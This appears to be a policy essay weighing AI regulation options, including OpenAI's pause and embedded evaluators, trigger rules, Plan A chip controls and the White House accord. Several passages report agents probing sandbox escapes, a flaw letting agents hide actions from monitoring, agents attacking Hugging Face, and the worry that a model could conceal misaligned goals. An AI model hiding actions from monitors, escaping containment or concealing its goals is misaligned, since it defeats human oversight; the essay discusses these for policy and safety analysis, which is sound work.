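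OpenAI also decided alone when to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

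Such short pauses can fix a particular fault, but they hardly change the overall pace. OpenAI's September pause lasted at most 11 days, or 3% of a year. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to stop for half of every year to return to its former average.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. But evaluators mainly provide information, while the two steps that could slow development need the agreement of rivals. METR, which was still studying Anthropic when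 Amodei published the essay, found that research there was moving faster than before.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators and spoke of "employee-like access". In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside the company for four months.
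- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate study of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

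This is much less than employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

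The publication terms are stronger than the access. According to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so they should learn where information is missing, though they may not learn what it is.

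Commentators disagree about why OpenAI agreed to the assessments. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure, because OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. Both can be right, because the accord has no legal force but OpenAI had publicly promised to follow it. Still, an accord that companies can interpret for themselves is weak protection if AI advances quickly. If OpenAI ended the assessments after this first phase, no American law would require it to resume them.

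### Compulsory testing

People who find the package inadequate usually ask first for mandatory tests. A rule requiring tests only before release, as in Clark's example, would miss models that a company uses only for its own research, but the broader rule that Governor Newsom's panel proposed would cover them.

Testing by itself only produces information. To prevent harm, a law must also specify which results should block a release or a training run, and who decides when the results are ambiguous. Legislators may find choosing those results harder than the testing itself, since a model that passes may still be dangerous.

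If transformative AI is decades away, the burden of the rule depends mainly on how many models it covers. Analysts expect about 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Testing each of them once for two weeks would take 400 weeks of work, or about a year for eight teams, and users would wait longer for mostly harmless products. A rule limited to the few most capable models would require much less testing and delay, but somebody would have to keep updating the list of covered models.

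### Duties that take effect on a trigger

A less expensive approach is the kind of "if-then" rule that Winter and Bullock suggest. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that AI companies' policies already contain triggers, such as a test result that requires stricter safeguards. These triggers cover only what one company does internally, not how other developers, cloud providers, power companies or ministries should respond, so those groups might hold their first serious conversation in the middle of a crisis.

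Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of a company but cannot yet improve itself. Each organisation would file a plan that states what would make it act, what it would do and how much money or staff it has set aside. Officials would compare the plans to find gaps, and test them in drills. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also deposit a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their plan required it.

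Other fields have similar arrangements. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report possible health emergencies within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for describing nuclear incidents. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses even among those who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. A registry would reduce participants' uncertainty about one another, though it would not show where the danger point is.

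If AI progressed slowly, a registry would waste some paperwork and tie up the money in the bonds, so it would be low-regret in the same way as the package. The drawback of such a modest policy is that companies would write their own plans. Mengesha thinks transparency alone may improve coordination substantially, without legal commitments. That seems optimistic for a competitive race, where a company that promised to stop would want to be sure its rivals would stop too.

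Any trigger also depends on a measurement that people accept. Suppose a law required a company to slow down once AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached that point. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, while the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Legal disputes over such a trigger could last longer than the fast scenario.

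Better measurements may not come in time either. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Naam believes the gap between forecasts and AI's performance on real work is widening every month, so he thinks a trigger based on test scores would go off too early. Regular reassessment, which Sarma and colleagues prefer to automatic responses, avoids that error but leaves officials free to do nothing. One compromise would be a trigger that sets a short deadline for a named official to impose the rule or publish reasons for not doing so.

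### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants governments to go much further. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of what it thinks the United States should do. The plan follows from Kokotajlo's view of alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want. He thinks a capable AI system might recognise that it has the wrong goals and hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers could not rely on tests to reveal the fault. He also expects developers to have to stop and start again several times, which would take more than a few months. If he is right, the low-regret package could work perfectly and still produce reassuring reports about a dangerous model.

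Scott Alexander explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of advanced chips. They tell the few companies that design and make chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
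3. They move the chips to licensed data centres where each side can monitor what the other is computing.
4. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, with superintelligence following around 2040.

Neither side has to trust the other. By the project's calculation, a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The plan also requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have to destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise the race would resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

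The monitoring equipment is cheap compared with AI spending. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of a few billion dollars for the first devices, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. The larger drawbacks are that the scheme slows the technology and gives power to two governments. Alexander concedes that stopping technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and that even small slowdowns cause preventable poverty and deaths. But he argues that the plan's "slow" world would still grow faster than today's optimists expect, because expert-level AI would be working throughout.

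That answer assumes powerful AI is close. Alexander accepts that if AI merely brings a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything, and he says the plan then wouldn't matter much either way. This understates the regret. The capability ceiling would do little harm if AI never reached it, but two governments would still decide who could buy advanced chips, inspectors would still be in the data centres, and companies would have given away research they had paid for. Some companies would probably invest less as a result.

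Plan A would also be hard to carry out in time under the fast forecasts. Alexander says the monitoring technology needs one to two years, so a crash programme that began in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. That is too late for Lifland's median and barely in time for Kokotajlo's. In the interview, Kokotajlo and his host imagined a president facing the decision in 2028 or 2029. The project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

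Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. He suggests, among other options, limiting how companies divide their computing power, for example by reserving 80% for customers and leaving 20% for research. Such a cap would act directly on the research that worries him and would not need a treaty. It would also do more harm in a slow scenario than Plan A's ceiling, because it would apply from the first day. A company that had been using half its computing power for research would have to cut that share by 60%, whether or not the research was dangerous.

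### The case against betting on speed

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose measures of this kind even as a precaution. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that confining powerful AI to a few approved organisations creates single points of failure, where one theft or one corrupt official could do enormous harm. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, banks and computer networks to withstand misuse whoever holds the model. Plan A tries to meet part of this objection by requiring open research and letting other companies and countries catch up, but access to chips would still pass through licensed sites. Resilience works best against harm that comes in many small incidents, from which people can learn. It is poorly suited to Kokotajlo's main fear, a failure that stays hidden until it is too late to learn anything, just as Plan A's controls are poorly suited to the single points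 of failure that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that a plan designed around today's world may not fit the world in which transformative AI arrives. By 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a different public mood after large job losses, and a Chinese chip industry that export controls helped create. He therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to present circumstances, and less willing to say things that would discredit them if transformative AI took longer to arrive. American controls that depend on foreign customers having no alternative would not survive the growth of Chinese chip-making, but a deal between Washington and Beijing might, because China would control its own factories under the plan.

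He also gives a reason to keep investing in slow measures. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. At a one in two chance, it would keep only half.

Others reply that this comparison leaves out leverage. If transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared for it and the danger will probably be greater, so each piece of work matters more. People can also target their work better when the world still resembles the present one. Work that assumes an early date often remains useful later, while the reverse is less common. Testers who rush to get clearances in 2027, for example, will still have them in 2030. Sarma and colleagues agree that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones.

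This argument is strong for research, staff and preparation, but weaker for Plan A or a cap on research, which would do harm if the early date were wrong.

Suppose a government treats arrival within five years as fast progress and splits the remaining probability evenly between slow and middling progress. With the invented figures in the earlier table, strict licensing then does better on average than the light package once the chance of fast progress exceeds about 22%. Ord's one in five is just below that threshold, and an even chance is far above it. But if the package reliably led to licensing as soon as fast progress became clear, reducing the damage from 80 to 45, the threshold would rise to about 49%. On these figures, a government that could act on a warning that quickly could reasonably start with the light package if it put the chance of fast progress below roughly one half. A government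 with no authority to act on METR's findings could not count on responding that quickly.

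## Why people with opposed forecasts endorse the same measures

In November 2025 Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor jointly asked for information about rapid AI progress to reach the public quickly. A year later METR reported that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is the sort of information they meant. But their joint statement does not cover what a government should do with such a finding, and the two sides' worldviews suggest different responses.

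### Agreement without shared reasons

People often support the same practice for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, judges who disagree about why free speech matters may still agree that a particular protester should go free. A well-known case is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

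Sunstein contrasts this with cases where people agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. Nearly everybody accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Two supporters of "transparency" in AI may want the same rule for different reasons, or they may want different rules that go by that name.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted to bring together people worried about present problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people worried about much more powerful future systems. They thought the approach suited cases where people faced an urgent practical problem together but could not settle their dispute soon. They also feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. One of their precedents was the community of scientists who opposed anti-missile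 defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Agreement between people with opposed forecasts is some evidence that a measure is no-regret. Kokotajlo, who expects fast progress, and Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, both support hiring government experts. Their joint support is stronger evidence than support from two people with the same forecast. But neither has estimated what the policy would cost or save, and neither forecast covers a world in which AI progress stalls.

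### The joint essay

The essay that the two camps published in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. There, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find that their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

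They agreed on several policies:

- **Openness:** the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. Independent auditors should examine AI systems during and after training, and governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- **Government capacity:** officials should be able to follow AI's progress and spread, test models, and coordinate defences that people outside the AI companies have to carry out.
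- **Secret progress:** governments should watch for rapid improvement that a company hides. News of capability trends, safety incidents and test results should reach the public quickly.
- **Caution with AI systems:** people should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and should not let current systems run critical infrastructure or nuclear weapons on their own.

The point about secrecy fits Sunstein's description. Kokotajlo's group fears that hidden progress could lead to superintelligence before anyone outside the company knows. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would happen, but think secrecy would obstruct oversight however important AI becomes.

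The list covers four of the five measures in the low-regret package in some form. It omits the fifth, compute monitoring, as well as licensing, pauses and limits on computing power. Each writer had to accept every point, so they probably didn't all agree on the missing measures.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

The two camps had opposed long-term forecasts but similar ones for the years to 2029, so it is less surprising that they agree on policy. Results from 2026 show how accurate the shared forecasts have been so far.

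Their prediction about benchmarks came true faster than they expected. They thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed.

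They also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. The manuscripts seriously challenge the prediction in mathematics, where checking is unusually easy. Evidence from laboratory science is weaker. When Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, a Copenhagen group told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

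The writers also predicted that AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. The agents that attacked Hugging Face over about three days in July 2026 are hard to describe as tools, although the writers never said how long a "long period" was.

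Their more cautious predictions look better. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's longer research tasks in October 2026, which suggests reliability remains a problem.

The forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 is now in doubt within one camp. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Lifland has since moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. That is a different milestone, but his group expects automated research to greatly speed up progress towards strong AGI. The two camps may therefore now disagree about the next two years as well as the next twenty. Their agreement on policy will face a harder test than in 2025, when neither side thought a decision was so close.

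### Whether there is a middle ground

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing parts of the two worldviews may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two sides disagree about how technology causes social change. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong as a whole. They also reject the idea that it is the sceptical extreme. They compare AI to electricity and suggest that their view may already be the moderate position some readers are looking for.

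This warning applies less to their own work than it seems to. They write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. A minister who expects hospitals and law firms to adopt AI slowly could still worry about what it does inside the company that built it, and would then have good reasons to want both economic statistics and inspections of AI laboratories.

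Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. They expect even the relatively easy measures to be very hard to put into practice, and they see little hope for radical ones if governments cannot manage these. That gives supporters of strict rules a reason to back the easier measures first, as a test of whether a government can carry out any AI policy at all.

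In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply written before the joint essay, Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both sides supported transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagreed about what to do when one goal conflicts with another. As the AI Futures Project reads them, Narayanan and Kapoor would err on the side of worrying less about existential risk, while its own members would give great weight to the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

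The sharpest dispute was over whether governments should stop powerful AI from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor say that stopping the spread would weaken society's ability to cope with surprises. The AI Futures Project asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily by supervising a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is a persuasive argument that a few large institutions are easier to control, but it does not address the worry that they may fail together.

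RAND researchers have looked for agreement on broader goals. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to coexist with AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and an international security arrangement stable enough for countries to build this coexistence. Yuan (2026), in a piece of the same title, introduces a Chinese translation made at Fudan University and highlights the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination.

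This may help diplomats begin a conversation, but governments can accept such a principle and still disagree about inspections and chips. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an imagined AI crisis. The participants shared a goal, but their recommendations differed according to their beliefs about the time available, China and safety.

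### Where the agreement thins

A legislature that turns "transparency" or "testing" into law has to decide whom the rule covers, who receives the information and what happens after a bad result. Those who expect fast progress and those who expect AI to be a normal technology have reason to answer differently:

| Decision | Fast progress | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The few companies that train the most capable models, including models that only their staff use | Also the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI |
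| Who receives the information | Specialists who can judge the speed of AI research and alert a minister | Regulators of medicine, finance and employment, and the public |
| What follows a bad result | Limits on training or on AI research | Limits on risky uses, and stronger defences for the people and systems at risk |

Supporters of the same modest law can also disagree about who should receive the information. Winter and Bullock want companies to send sensitive details to a federal office, because they think states generally can't handle them securely. California already collects confidential summaries itself. The joint essay argues that much of the information should be public.

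A bill can lose supporters with each decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of legislators favour a testing rule in principle, and that each of the three decisions drives away a quarter of the remaining supporters. Support falls to 60%, then 45%, then 34%, and the bill fails although most legislators wanted testing. Sponsors can avoid this by leaving out the hardest decision. California, for example, kept its transparency law and dropped compulsory audits.

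Stix and Maas warned that people who agree only on a broad value, such as "responsible AI", stop debating their differences without gaining a policy they can carry out. They recommended tying every agreement to a specific action. By that standard, the joint essay is strongest on hiring government experts and weakest on auditing, because it does not specify who should choose the auditors or act on their findings.

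This agreement is weakest after a new finding. Kokotajlo could read METR's report on Anthropic as a reason to limit research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Yet they concede, in a passage that Asterisk reprinted, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research could change both sides' views.

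A government that wants an agreement to survive bad news could ask both camps beforehand which results would change their advice. It would help if Narayanan and Kapoor carried out their plan to turn their project for comparing AI agents into an early warning system that shows when agents can do work with transformative effects.

### The label as persuasion

An advocate can argue for a no-regret measure without convincing a minister that transformative AI is near. Many ministers would find that claim hard to believe, and an advocate who gave a date could lose their trust if it passed without transformative AI arriving. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting with members of Congress at which estimates of when AI would match human abilities varied widely. Several participants said that expert forecasts had shortened and took this as a further reason to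 plan early. Anyone who accepts uncertainty itself as a reason to prepare can support early planning without choosing among the estimates.

Calling a measure "no-regret" or "low-regret" also changes what its opponents have to prove. Critics can oppose licensing by pointing to its cost, but to oppose requiring a quarterly email, they have to explain why even that is too much.

Winter and Bullock show how one proposal can attract people with contradictory aims. They tell those who want strict rules that light measures are realistic now and that supporting them is compatible with campaigning for more. They tell those who want no rules that an unprepared government may panic and regulate harshly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over advanced AI development in a vast national project, while the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin wants to avoid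 such centralisation by developing technology that favours defence. Winter and Bullock also argue that competent officials would make Aschenbrenner's project go better and Buterin's open future more likely.

All of these people could sensibly support the package, since each hopes that information will prove them right. But some support it as a step towards strict rules and others as a safeguard against them, so at least one group will be disappointed. Winter and Bullock are open about this, making both appeals in the same essay. Privately making one appeal to a safety campaigner and the other to a technology investor is harder to defend.

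The label has a drawback even when everyone uses it honestly. Stix and Maas noted that a quick agreement on one policy might cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. In AI policy, people set aside the argument about timelines, which largely determines whether licensing is worthwhile. A government could spend years agreeing on reports and then have to decide about a pause within weeks, without having had that argument.

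### What each side suspects

Because the measures cost little, critics often question the motives of the people who propose them. In October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that hurt start-ups. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, who had brought the phrase "no regret" into AI policy seven months earlier. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

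Safety advocates suspect almost the reverse. They fear that companies support light rules so that legislators will leave out the strict ones.

The lobbying record gives some support to both suspicions, but more to the safety advocates':

- **2022:** OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk under the planned AI Act, as Time magazine reported the following year. By then its chief executive was calling for global regulation.
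- **2024:** OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic endorsed SB 53.
- **November 2025:** a political campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target.
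- **February 2026:** Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal most clearly fits the safety advocates' theory, because the company offered a voluntary measure in exchange for protection from binding ones. OpenAI's later calls for mandatory rules count against the theory, although they came only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Sacks's theory would explain support for a licensing system much better than it explains Anthropic's support for SB 53, which spares most of the start-ups that Anthropic supposedly wants to burden. He may fear that SB 53 will lead to licensing. The campaign against the New York bill's sponsor shows that some investors thought even a light law worth fighting, which is evidence against the view that the whole industry welcomes such laws as protection.

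Anthropic's support for light laws is consistent with either theory and with a sincere belief in those laws. A better test would be whether a company supports a rule that slows it down or reduces its sales. Winter and Bullock report that some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits, which are somewhat more demanding than publication. A company's motive does not determine whether a rule is good. It mainly helps a legislator predict how the company will respond to a stricter proposal.

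### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to stop the models from hacking other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and an independent board committee will read the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems.

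People endorsed the accord for opposed reasons. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, called the accord only "a start". The text allows both views because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

The signatories left the contested decisions to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the text sets no single testing method. Baker Botts adds that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called its promises "morally binding". The auditors report to the company's own board, while the joint essay favored making such findings public. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*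 (2026) contrasts this arrangement with Trump's June order, which created a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine models before their release.

The promises became more specific on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement that the companies will form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then. These deadlines let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor found anything or the company responded.

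Safety advocates can reasonably see the accord as support for their suspicion, because the companies gained official approval for policing themselves just as public pressure for binding rules was growing. But the accord hasn't ended that pressure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports both the accord and the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The advocates' suspicion would have stronger support if companies cited the accord as a reason to reject a state bill, or if Congress used it to justify overriding state laws. Sacks's fear that light measures lead to heavy ones would gain support if the accord's promises became legal duties and then licensing requirements.

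### Who is missing

The agreement between the two camps leaves out many of the people Stix and Maas hoped to include. Their 2021 paper suggested four subjects on which people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could cooperate: the responsible publication of AI research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. None of these is among the five measures in the low-regret package. For example, someone rejected for a job by a biased program would gain little from a report on whether its developer's newest model can help build a weapon.

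Critics who focus on present harms might still want transparency. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, called for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and how they build their systems. They opposed a campaign for a pause because they thought it drew attention to imagined future dangers and away from the exploitation of workers and other present harms. They could support a transparency bill and still be dismayed by a law like SB 53, which concentrates on catastrophes.

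The AI Futures Project replies that these concerns already receive more attention than catastrophic risk. It estimates that at major AI conferences, papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one, and says that most state AI bills address issues such as bias, privacy and child sexual abuse images. That is a fair answer to a complaint about neglect, but a government still needs these critics' view of the package, because its specialists could spend their time on reports that do nothing for people AI already harms.

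People who oppose any AI-specific rule are absent for a different reason. Thierer and others who favour permissionless innovation would rather enforce existing laws, so making a new rule cheaper doesn't answer their objection. The administration is partly following that approach. Its new Super Intelligence Force will consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. If courts and regulators could deal with AI accidents under those laws, a separate reporting rule would be less useful than its supporters assume.

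Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their original essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces now depend on models from civilian companies, so military competition may stop a government from restricting those companies even when it has good reason to.
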